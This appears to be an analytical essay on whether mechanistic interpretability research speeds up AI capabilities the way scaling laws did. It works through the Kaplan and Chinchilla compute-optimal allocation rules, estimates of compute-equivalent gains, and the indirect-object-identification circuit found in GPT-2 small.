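# Scaling laws as a guide to the capability spillover of mechanistic interpretability

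## Scaling laws, mechanistic interpretability and what counts as capability spillover

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used to train it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a model's internal patterns represent and what its components do. AI safety researchers helped build both fields. Scaling laws then changed how companies train language models and gave them more capability for the same money. Some people in AI safety expect interpretability research, which is meant to make AI understandable, to make it powerful sooner as well. Others think the two fields are too different for scaling laws to be a guide to the effects of interpretability.

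### How a language model learns

At each position in a text, a language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word, by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Training minimises the *loss*, which is the model's average error over these predictions. The error for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the first systematic study of the subject, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would have produced a loss of about 10.8.

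*Parameters* are the model's adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly runs text through the model, calculates the loss and nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers it. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

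Most modern language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to these numbers, and later layers work from the running total. The layers contain two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions. Each head calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. Multi-layer perceptrons transform the information at each position separately. The numbers computed for a particular input are the *activations*. They change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. Because each component's output is added to the total, researchers can split a model's answer into contributions from its parts. This is one reason transformers are well suited to this kind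 of analysis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### The two kinds of finding

A scaling law describes how loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the amount of computation, so long as the others do not hold it back. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, so halving the loss would take about thirteen doublings, or a model roughly nine thousand times larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, argues that accurate budgeting matters because, with returns this slow, a badly divided budget wastes a great deal of money. A developer with a fixed budget can use the law to find the *compute-optimal allocation*, the split between model size and training data that gives the lowest predicted loss. Developers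 can do this without knowing why the curves have the shape they do, and had relied on them for years before Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offered, in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, what they describe as the first theory able to predict the exponents for modern language models. That theory covers only the case where data is the limit.

One kind of interpretability finding is a *feature*, a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. The activations at some point in the network can be pictured as a position in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction is a particular mixture of those dimensions, and the distance along it indicates how strongly the feature is present. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues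 call something a feature only if its activation predicts that the concept is present and changing the activation changes the behaviour that goes with the concept. They cite a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request, but add that even such a result leaves open whether the model also represents refusal elsewhere.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the best-known circuit, two attention heads work together. The second, called an *induction head*, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by checking whether it alone recovers the full model's performance on inputs that exercise the behaviour it is meant to explain. Other methods trace how a model arrived at a particular token. Barez and colleagues note that behaviour unfolding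 over many tokens is still hard to explain in this way.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. They collect activations for many labelled examples, such as words marked as nouns or verbs, and fit the probe to predict the labels. The fitted weights define a direction in activation space. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene on the activations and observe what changes.

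This literature often uses two techniques. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one recognisable feature. *Steering* means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely.

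Researchers use the same techniques for different purposes. Barez and colleagues survey the field to ask whether understanding models makes them safer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, survey more than 200 papers and sort the applications by whether they improve alignment, capability or efficiency. Any AI company would want the gains in capability and efficiency, whatever it thought about safety.

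### Capability spillover

*Capability spillover* is an improvement in what AI systems can do, or in the cost of building them, that results from research aimed at understanding or safety and would not have come as soon without it. An older term for much the same thing is "capabilities externalities", which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses for general improvements in a model that are a side effect of safety work. One of the paper's examples is training on human preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so teaching a model what users prefer can also make it smarter. "Capability spillover" is a neutral term, since more capable systems may be safer in some respects and more dangerous in others.

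Spillover can happen in four ways. The simplest is direct use, in which a developer applies a result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a broad review of the field, lists candidates such as skipping the parts of a computation that do not affect the answer, choosing training data according to its influence on the model, and fine-tuning only the components that matter for a task. Such uses are easy to check because someone can train or run the model with and without the change and compare the results.

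Interpretability can also influence capabilities more loosely, through inspiration, as when an engineer reads that transformers rely on some mechanism and designs a new layer with it in mind. The finding doesn't specify how to build the layer, and the layer may work for reasons that have little to do with the finding. The evidence for this kind of influence is mostly citations and designers' own reports. Both are weak, partly because authors cite papers for many reasons.

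Interpretability also produces tools that may help a team get through its experiments faster, by showing which capability appeared when the training loss dropped or what a round of fine-tuning changed inside the model. This could speed up the whole programme even if no single improvement can be traced to the tool. The research can also attract money and people to AI. A curve that predicts how much a model will improve with ten times the computation can help persuade investors, and an elegant circuit may draw in a student who goes on to work on something other than interpretability. This last route is the hardest to measure, and it could either speed up or slow down capabilities research, because interpretability can also draw people away from that work.

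### Would it have come anyway?

The words "would not otherwise have come as soon" impose a counterfactual test. Suppose an interpretability finding leads one team to a method that halves the cost of training, and another team would have found the same method by trial and error eight months later. The spillover is eight months of cheaper training, because developers would have had the method after that anyway. An estimate therefore needs both the size of the gain and the length of the head start. A large gain with a short head start may matter less than a modest gain that nobody else was close to finding.

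Nobody can observe what would have happened without a finding, so the evidence has to be indirect. If people who had never seen the finding arrived at the same method at about the same time, the head start was short. A designer's statement that the finding gave them the idea establishes that it played a part, but not how long the idea would have taken to turn up without it. The number of people searching also matters. So many engineers are looking for cheaper ways to train models that few good ideas are likely to stay undiscovered for long. This reduces the spillover from every finding, including scaling laws, since any laboratory with enough computers could have fitted the same curves.

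For the size of a gain, the usual measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to match the old method's performance. With invented numbers:

The new method reaches a loss of 2.5 with 1 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the old method, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate the figure differently. They take a model trained with computation C, measure how well it does with the improvement added, estimate the training computation C′ that an unimproved model would need to do equally well, and divide C′ by C. This works for benchmark scores as well as for loss, so it can measure improvements made after training, including steering. The result depends heavily on the benchmark, however. For InstructGPT,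 a model that OpenAI tuned on human feedback, they report a gain of more than 3,900-fold at following instructions, more than 130-fold on some other language tests, and none on many others.

A compute-equivalent gain also depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared small transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced. The transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Separate gains also cannot be multiplied together. When the researchers combined several improvements, they got little more than a third of what the individual figures predicted. A compute-equivalent gain is thus close to meaningless without a stated scale and point of comparison. The researchers estimate that Chinchilla, the 2022 revision of the rule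 for compute-optimal allocation, gave a gain of 3.7. They also cite an estimate that the computation behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. On that trend, a gain of 5 equals a little over a year of growth, and a gain of 1.2 equals about seven weeks.

### Absolute and relative spillover

People who disagree about interpretability are often measuring different things. Absolute spillover is the capability gain from a piece of research, and relative spillover is that gain divided by the research's safety benefit. Suppose one project yields ten units of safety and two of capability, and another yields one of each. The first project has twice the absolute spillover of the second but a fifth of the relative spillover. Real projects are harder to compare, partly because no such units exist.

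Hendrycks and Mazeika endorse both standards. They advise researchers in general to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and more cautious researchers to avoid capability side effects altogether. They want researchers to measure a method's effect on a safety metric and, separately, on something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy at classifying images. They also want safety work to add something that ordinary progress would not have brought. Image classifiers get better at flagging unusual inputs as they get more accurate, so a method that improves flagging only by raising accuracy fails this test. This advice is sensible, but measuring one model before and after applying a method catches direct use and misses the other three routes. A ratio also ranks a trivial project with no spillover above every useful project that has some. It seems better to subtract the capability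 gain, weighted by how much harm one thinks it does, from the safety benefit. Any disagreement would then be about the weight, which is probably the right thing to disagree about.

A researcher who points out that interpretability has contributed almost nothing to the best models is making a claim about absolute spillover. Relative spillover is the concern when someone argues for publishing because interpretability has far fewer researchers than capabilities research. Absolute spillover can also grow over time while relative spillover stays constant, if better understanding improves safety and capability in proportion.

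### Three differences and two readings

Scaling laws and interpretability differ in at least three ways that might affect how much each spills over into capabilities. First, a scaling law describes loss, the quantity that training minimises, whereas a feature or circuit is something inside the model whose connection to loss researchers still have to work out. Second, a scaling law gives a model size and an amount of data for a given budget, and a circuit diagram offers no comparable guidance. Third, a scaling law takes little work to apply once someone has done the training runs behind it, while mechanistic analysis, according to Barez and colleagues, takes a lot of computation and researchers' time and slows down experiments.

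On the structural view, these differences come from the kind of knowledge that interpretability produces, and they will persist however good the field becomes. On the maturity view, they exist because the field is young and does not yet explain enough, and a fuller account of how models work would bear on loss, guide design choices and justify the resources spent on it. The two views agree fairly well about the record so far, but they disagree about whether developers would learn from successful interpretability how to build better models or go on training them much as they do now.

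## How scaling laws changed the training of language models

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models, and the same team trained GPT-3 partly because of them. These laws led developers to build models that were far too large for their compute budgets, as a team at DeepMind showed two years later. DeepMind's revised scaling laws made training several times cheaper.

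### The 2020 fits and the advice to build larger models

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They did not count *embedding parameters*, which store the numbers the model starts from for each token in its vocabulary, because the curves were neater without them. Loss followed a power law in parameters (with an exponent of 0.076), data (0.095) and well-allocated computation (0.050). The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones, so developers could worry less about depth and width and concentrate on size.

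The researchers then worked out how to divide a growing computation budget between model size and data. They concluded that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of computation and the best amount of data as the 0.27 power, so a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Model size should grow faster because a larger model learns more from each token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that this result looks odd, since loss falls faster with data than with parameters. On these fits, a developer does best to train a very large model and stop well before it has learned all it can. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would take 65% less computation than the usual practice of training a smaller model almost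 to that point, a compute-equivalent gain of nearly 3.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that no theory supported its fits, so there was no good way to tell where they would stop working. It also noted that two of its equations contradicted each other if extended far enough. At around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, the predicted loss fell below what such a slowly growing dataset could support. The paper put this point many orders of magnitude beyond its experiments and said the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Less than two years later, developers had reached the region where the laws were bound to fail. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher used 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

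### Who did the work, and why

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, with guidance from Dario Amodei, and all three later helped found Anthropic, an AI company that declares a focus on safety. The paper's acknowledgements list several people known for work on AI safety, including Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), members of its future founding team developed scaling laws in 2019, and the same team then led the effort to train GPT-3, justified "in part by these results". This is a company's account of its own history, but Anthropic had reason to play down this link as well as to take credit for it, since it warns in the same document against safety research that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology.

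The people who did this work cared about safety, but it is less clear that they did it for the sake of safety. The 2020 paper does not mention safety as a motive. In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, submitted to the US Senate, Kaplan (2023) recalls that the researchers had noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter, and that they made this idea precise in 2019. He then turns directly to reasons for concern, such as the difficulty of controlling systems that rival their designers. He treats the laws as a forecast that gives people reason to take safety seriously. Anthropic's 2023 document classes research that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research, which the company generally does not publish. Much of the 2020 paper would fit that description. Its effect on capabilities still counts as spillover, because the paper aimed to understand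 how performance depends on scale, but it is a weaker precedent for research that aims to make AI safe.

The same people fitted the curves and trained the model, so keeping the paper secret would not have stopped them from using the finding.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, went back to the question of how to split a budget. They worked at DeepMind and trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways. One was to find the run with the lowest loss at each level of computation. Another was to fix nine budgets, train models of different sizes on each, and see which size did best. Both methods indicated that model size and data should grow at practically the same rate, each roughly as the square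 root of computation. The third method was to fit a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

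Training costs about C = 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget who chooses N has also chosen D, which must equal C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves only N to choose:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger model shrinks the second term and, because it leaves less computation for data, raises the third. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

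Multiplying by N and writing D for C/(6N) again gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, making the model 1% larger would now reduce the size penalty by exactly as much as the accompanying 1% cut in data would increase the data penalty. Solving for N, and then for D, gives the compute-optimal allocation:

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the published constants, G is about 1.34 and the exponents are 0.45 for model size and 0.55 for data. When computation grows tenfold, the model should therefore be 2.8 times larger and trained on 3.5 times as much text. The 2020 advice would have made the model 5.4 times larger and used 1.9 times as much text.

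### Gopher against Chinchilla

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion with a model a quarter of the size, which they named Chinchilla, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these predictions, with rounding:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
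| Computation, as 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Penalty for finite size, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for finite data, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises the loss by 0.03 and its extra training text lowers it by 0.09, for a net reduction of about 0.057. Loss falls so slowly with scale that even this small reduction is equivalent to a large increase in computation. By the same formula, a model with well-balanced size and training text could have matched Gopher's loss with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of what Gopher used.

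Chinchilla was larger than the formula's optimum. For Gopher's budget, the published constants give about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues report 40 billion parameters, presumably because they used unrounded constants. Their other two methods gave nearly 70 billion, and they chose the larger figure partly because it needed less data. The formula's predicted loss at the optimum is 1.931, only 0.006 lower than Chinchilla's. A developer can miss the optimal model size by a factor of two without much harm, but Gopher was too large by a factor of four or more.

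Gopher's training budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, so the prediction needed a test at full scale. In that test, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in 4. Its score also exceeded 63.4%, the best MMLU score that professional-style forecasts had predicted for June 2023, more than a year later. On BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

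Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher probably came from its better optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into corrections to the parameters. In smaller tests, the new optimiser improved results by itself. The mixture of training text also differed slightly, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that they had only two comparable runs at this scale. They made a more controlled comparison with 10²¹ FLOP, training one model at the size that Kaplan's rule recommended, 4.7 billion parameters, and one at their own recommended size, 2.8 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. Together, the two tests leave little doubt that Kaplan's rule recommended models that were too large.

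### Why the first advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, however short. This was a reasonable guess, but Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, showed that it explains very little. They reproduced the original set-up and corrected it one step at a time, using over 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. After each step they measured the exponent that links the best model size to computation. On one of their two datasets, it fell as follows:

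| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also tuning the optimiser settings for each model size | 0.50 |

The first error was in counting computation. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters and the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Omitting the last layer hardly matters in a large model, where it is a small part of the whole, but it missed about 90% of the computation in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained. Small models therefore seemed to need much less computation than they did, which changed the slope of the whole curve.

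The second error was in the *warmup*, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the whole training run should have been for small models with small budgets. These models needed extra tokens to get through the warmup, so the best amount of data looked too high at small budgets and seemed to grow too slowly as budgets increased. The remaining error came mostly from using batches so large that small models received only a few hundred weight updates. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this problem and adjusted for it afterwards, which lowered their exponent from a raw 0.88 to the published 0.73. Correcting the learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final set-up reached 0.50 without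 that correction.

All of these errors were worst in small models, so they distorted the small-model end of the curve. A developer who extended the curve by a factor of a thousand or more magnified the distortion. Nobody could have seen the resulting error at the scale of the original experiments.

The mistake was expensive because other developers also built models that were too large for their training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Microsoft and NVIDIA's MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about 0.5 per parameter. Chinchilla used 20. Porian and colleagues describe Kaplan's law as influential in setting the size of GPT-3 and several later models. All of these models were also more expensive to run than necessary, because the cost of producing each token rises with the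 number of parameters.

### How well the revised rule has held up

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) checked whether the Chinchilla fit contained a similar error. They used a standard formula to recalculate the parameter counts of 50 models from their published dimensions. None of the results matched the reported counts, and the differences averaged 7.4%, with a maximum of 15.2%. Repeating the fit with the recalculated counts barely changed the best ratio, which stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter across compute budgets.

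They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see what would break the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the recommended ratio but keeps it constant as budgets grow. Adding the same number to every count is more harmful because it changes small models' counts proportionally more than large ones', so the best ratio changes with scale. Leaving out embedding parameters is roughly this second kind of error. This is a good explanation of why that seemingly harmless omission did so much damage in 2020, while a discrepancy of up to 15% did none in 2022.

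The study is narrower than its title may suggest. It reanalyses the original runs, so it cannot show that 20 tokens per parameter is right for other kinds of text or for newer architectures. It also does not support the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published. At Gopher's budget, those constants imply more than 90 tokens per parameter, which is hard to reconcile with the other two methods. Schaeffer and colleagues used fitting code from a later replication to get their steadier figure of 20. The general rule that model size and data should grow together is much better established than any particular constants.

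Developers now often train models well past the compute-optimal point, because the Chinchilla calculation minimises loss for a given training budget and leaves out the computation needed to use the model afterwards. For Gopher's training budget, the optimum is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. By the formula, a model half that size could reach the same loss if it trained on 7.2 trillion tokens, which would take about 21% more computation. It would then need half as much computation for every token it processed, so the savings would equal the extra training computation after about 3.7 trillion tokens of use. For a model with many users, the extra training is worthwhile. Kaplan and colleagues had already remarked that smaller models save money in use, and Hoffmann and colleagues counted this among Chinchilla's advantages. Developers who depart from the optimum can still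 use the scaling law to calculate how much more training computation they will need to reach the same loss.

### The gain from better allocation

The compute-equivalent gain of 3.7 that Gundlach and colleagues give for the revised rule does not come from training large models. They took the Chinchilla formula as the truth, calculated the loss that a developer following Kaplan's rule would reach with a given budget, and then calculated how much less computation a developer following the Chinchilla rule would need for the same loss. The answer depends strongly on the budget. Their equation gives these gains:

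| Training computation | Gain from switching rules |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3 |

At the small compute budgets typical of the original experiments, the two rules are almost equally good, which helps explain why the error went unnoticed. The figure of 3.7 applies to the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, taken from a trend across notable models. The largest models of the time used far more compute.

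The researchers compare this 3.7-fold gain with the other improvements they studied, made between 2012 and 2023. The combined gain is 3,360-fold, the product of 3.7 from rebalancing, 352 from the move from LSTMs to transformers, and 2.6 from smaller improvements. On a logarithmic scale, which is the fair way to divide up a product, rebalancing contributed about 16%, a large share for a change that required no new architecture or hardware. The total is much less certain than the 3.7, because it rests on extending the LSTM curve far beyond the experiments. Even when the researchers hold the curve to their measurements at small scale, changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860.

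Gundlach and colleagues caution that they do not know which recipe developers actually followed, so their figure is not evidence that the change of rule caused the gain. Gopher's developers, for example, evidently accepted that models should be very large but did not apply Kaplan's rule exactly. As Gundlach and colleagues write the rule, Gopher's budget called for a model of about 800 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. The rule is open to other readings, but scaling up the model size that Hoffmann and colleagues took from it for their small comparison still gives nearly 500 billion parameters. Gopher had 280 billion. By the Chinchilla formula, it used about 4 times as much compute as necessary, compared with about 13 times if its developers had applied the rule as Gundlach and colleagues write it.

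Another problem with treating 3.7 as the spillover from scaling laws is that it compares the second rule with the first. Both came from the same line of research, so part of the gain came from correcting that research's own mistake. A better comparison would be with what developers would have done without scaling laws, but nobody knows what that was. Before 2020, researchers tended to train models nearly to convergence, which suggests they would have used smaller models and more data than GPT-3 did, and perhaps balanced the two better. But they chose model sizes largely by habit and would have had no reliable way to adjust them as budgets grew a thousandfold. The net gain from scaling laws was probably positive by the time of Chinchilla, but may well have been negative in the two years before it.

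The head start may also have been short. Earlier research on learning curves had found similar power laws, and Hoffmann and colleagues describe their own methods as easy to reproduce. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in computation, and at that rate a 3.7-fold gain equals about eleven months of growth. It was a one-off gain that other developers would probably have found before long.

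### Confidence that spending would pay

Better allocation gives a developer more capability for the same money, but scaling laws may also have persuaded developers to spend more. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that the laws "de-risk investments" in large models, because a developer who can predict a model's loss before training it can calculate what a given result will cost and compare that with what it is worth. Building large models then becomes more like ordinary engineering and less like trial and error. The paper says that many institutions had started producing large models in response to this predictability and to the prospect of using them in products such as search engines. It came from Anthropic, and its authors included Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who were describing the effects of their own work.

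Scaling laws predicted a model's loss, not what the model would be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues stress that particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. An investor who relied on the scaling law was therefore also assuming that lower loss would bring some useful abilities, even if nobody could say which.

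The curves encouraged more spending even though they describe very poor returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calculates from the 2020 exponent that halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times as much as the model before. Forethought attributes the enthusiasm for scaling to the low cost of training runs in 2020, which a large company could afford to increase even a thousandfold, and to the enormous potential value of the resulting systems. A predictable return, even a poor one, can also be a better investment than a good but uncertain one. The same essay notes that Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, have both credited the laws with leading them to increase scale rapidly.

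This is good evidence that the laws influenced the people who made the decisions, but much weaker evidence about how long those decisions would otherwise have taken. GPT-3 visibly wrote better than GPT-2, and that alone might have persuaded people to spend more. Spending had also begun to grow earlier. By Anthropic's account, the computation used for the largest models was already growing tenfold a year in the mid-2010s, before OpenAI's researchers fitted their scaling laws. But that growth started from small experiments, which a research group could pay for without having to convince anybody. Sustaining it took sums that somebody had to approve, and a forecast is most useful when someone is deciding whether to approve them.

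The effects on spending and allocation can both be expressed as multiples of computation. If confidence in the laws brought the growth in spending forward by eleven months, developers would have had about 3.7 times as much computation at any given date as they would have had without it, which equals the whole estimated gain from better allocation. If it brought the growth forward by two years, they would have had nearly 17 times as much. Neither figure is an estimate of what happened, but it seems quite plausible that the growth would have come a year or more later without the laws, because most AI researchers in 2019 considered the strategy simplistic. The effect on spending may therefore have been larger than the effect on allocation, although only the effect on allocation has been measured.

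## The case that interpretability spills over less by its nature

Before a training run begins, people have to choose the model's size and the amount of training text, and scaling laws were useful because they helped with those choices. Interpretability mostly studies what training does automatically. On the structural view, this is why interpretability spills over less into capabilities, and why progress in the field will not change that.

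### The argument in full

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. It cannot adjust the number of parameters in the same way, because a model with more parameters is a different model and needs its own training run. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore fitted a formula to hundreds of separate runs, which let them calculate how loss changes with model size. A circuit, by contrast, consists of parameter values that gradient descent found by itself.

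At its strongest, the structural view has four premises:

1. A scaling law describes loss, the quantity that training minimises. A circuit describes one of the means by which a particular trained model reaches its loss.
2. A scaling law gives a value for a design choice, which people have to make. A circuit is a set of parameter values, which gradient descent finds without help.
3. A developer can adopt the recommended value without knowing why the law holds. To profit from a circuit, a developer must first work out what change of design would lead to a better one, and the circuit does not include that information.
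4. People seldom manage this extra step. When they do, the advantage tends to vanish as models grow, or other engineers find the same improvement by trial and error.

On the structural view, interpretability will produce less capability spillover than scaling laws, however much researchers come to understand. Someone who holds this view can still accept that a circuit will occasionally inspire a better design, because the claim is about the amount of spillover.

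Hendrycks and a co-author drew much the same line in a 2022 post on open problems in AI safety. They wrote that insights from transparency research, their name for work on the inner workings of models, had not helped anyone improve a model. They excluded some ways of "understanding models better", such as scaling laws, from transparency research because these might well have capabilities externalities. They did not explain why the two should differ, but the premises above are one possible explanation.

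### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The argument is easier to judge with a real circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called *indirect object identification*. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's average probability was 49%.

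The researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence but swapped in the output that one head gives on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach only the components they were asking about. If the model's preference for the right name shrank, that head had been contributing. They then looked for the heads that this head relied on, and so on back towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

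| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", find "went" by means of the record left there, and so detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (four) | At the final "to", pick up the signal that "John" is a repeat and turn the name movers' attention away from it |
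| Name-mover heads (three) | At the final "to", attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads (two) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads (eight) | Take over the copying if the ordinary name movers stop working |

The "S" stands for the subject of the sentence. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

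When the researchers kept only these heads and replaced the output of all the others with an average, the gap between the model's scores for the two names was still 87% of its normal size. They found the backup heads when they disabled all three name movers at once and the gap shrank by only 5%. But the account is incomplete. A deliberate search found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, and the study did not try to explain the multi-layer perceptrons.

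### What a training team could do with it

Suppose a team about to train a new language model reads this explanation. The most direct use would be to build the circuit in by hand, but that would save almost nothing, because gradient descent produced the circuit without anyone designing it, and the finished model hardly ever gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

The team might instead look for wasteful components to remove, such as the negative name movers, which seem to work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues suspect, however, that these heads help the model to hedge, which can lower the loss. Suppose a model that has to choose between two names is right nine times out of ten. If it always gives its choice a probability of 0.99, its average loss is 0.47, because each mistake has a loss of 4.6. If it always gives its choice a probability of 0.9, its average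 loss is 0.33. Removing a head that makes the model less confident may therefore raise the loss.

The eight backup heads, which also look wasteful, may do useful work elsewhere, since the researchers examined only one kind of sentence. They guess that the backups result from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it cannot depend too heavily on any of them. This is the closest the study comes to a design choice, since a team might wonder whether dropout makes a model waste heads on spares. To learn whether less dropout would lower the loss, the team would still have to train models with and without it, and they could run that experiment without knowing about backup heads.

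The explanation also exposes a weakness. The model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, so repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John", the wrong name, did not increase errors. A team could add more text that repeats the right name to its training data, but the researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

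If a team planning another Gopher learned the Chinchilla ratio, it would make the model a quarter of the size and train it on almost five times as much text.

The possible reductions in loss also differ greatly in size. A probability of 49% corresponds to a loss of about 0.7. If one token in 10,000 depended on this task (an invented figure), a perfect circuit would lower the model's average loss by at most about 0.00007. Chinchilla's predicted loss was 0.057 lower than Gopher's, a difference roughly 800 times as large.

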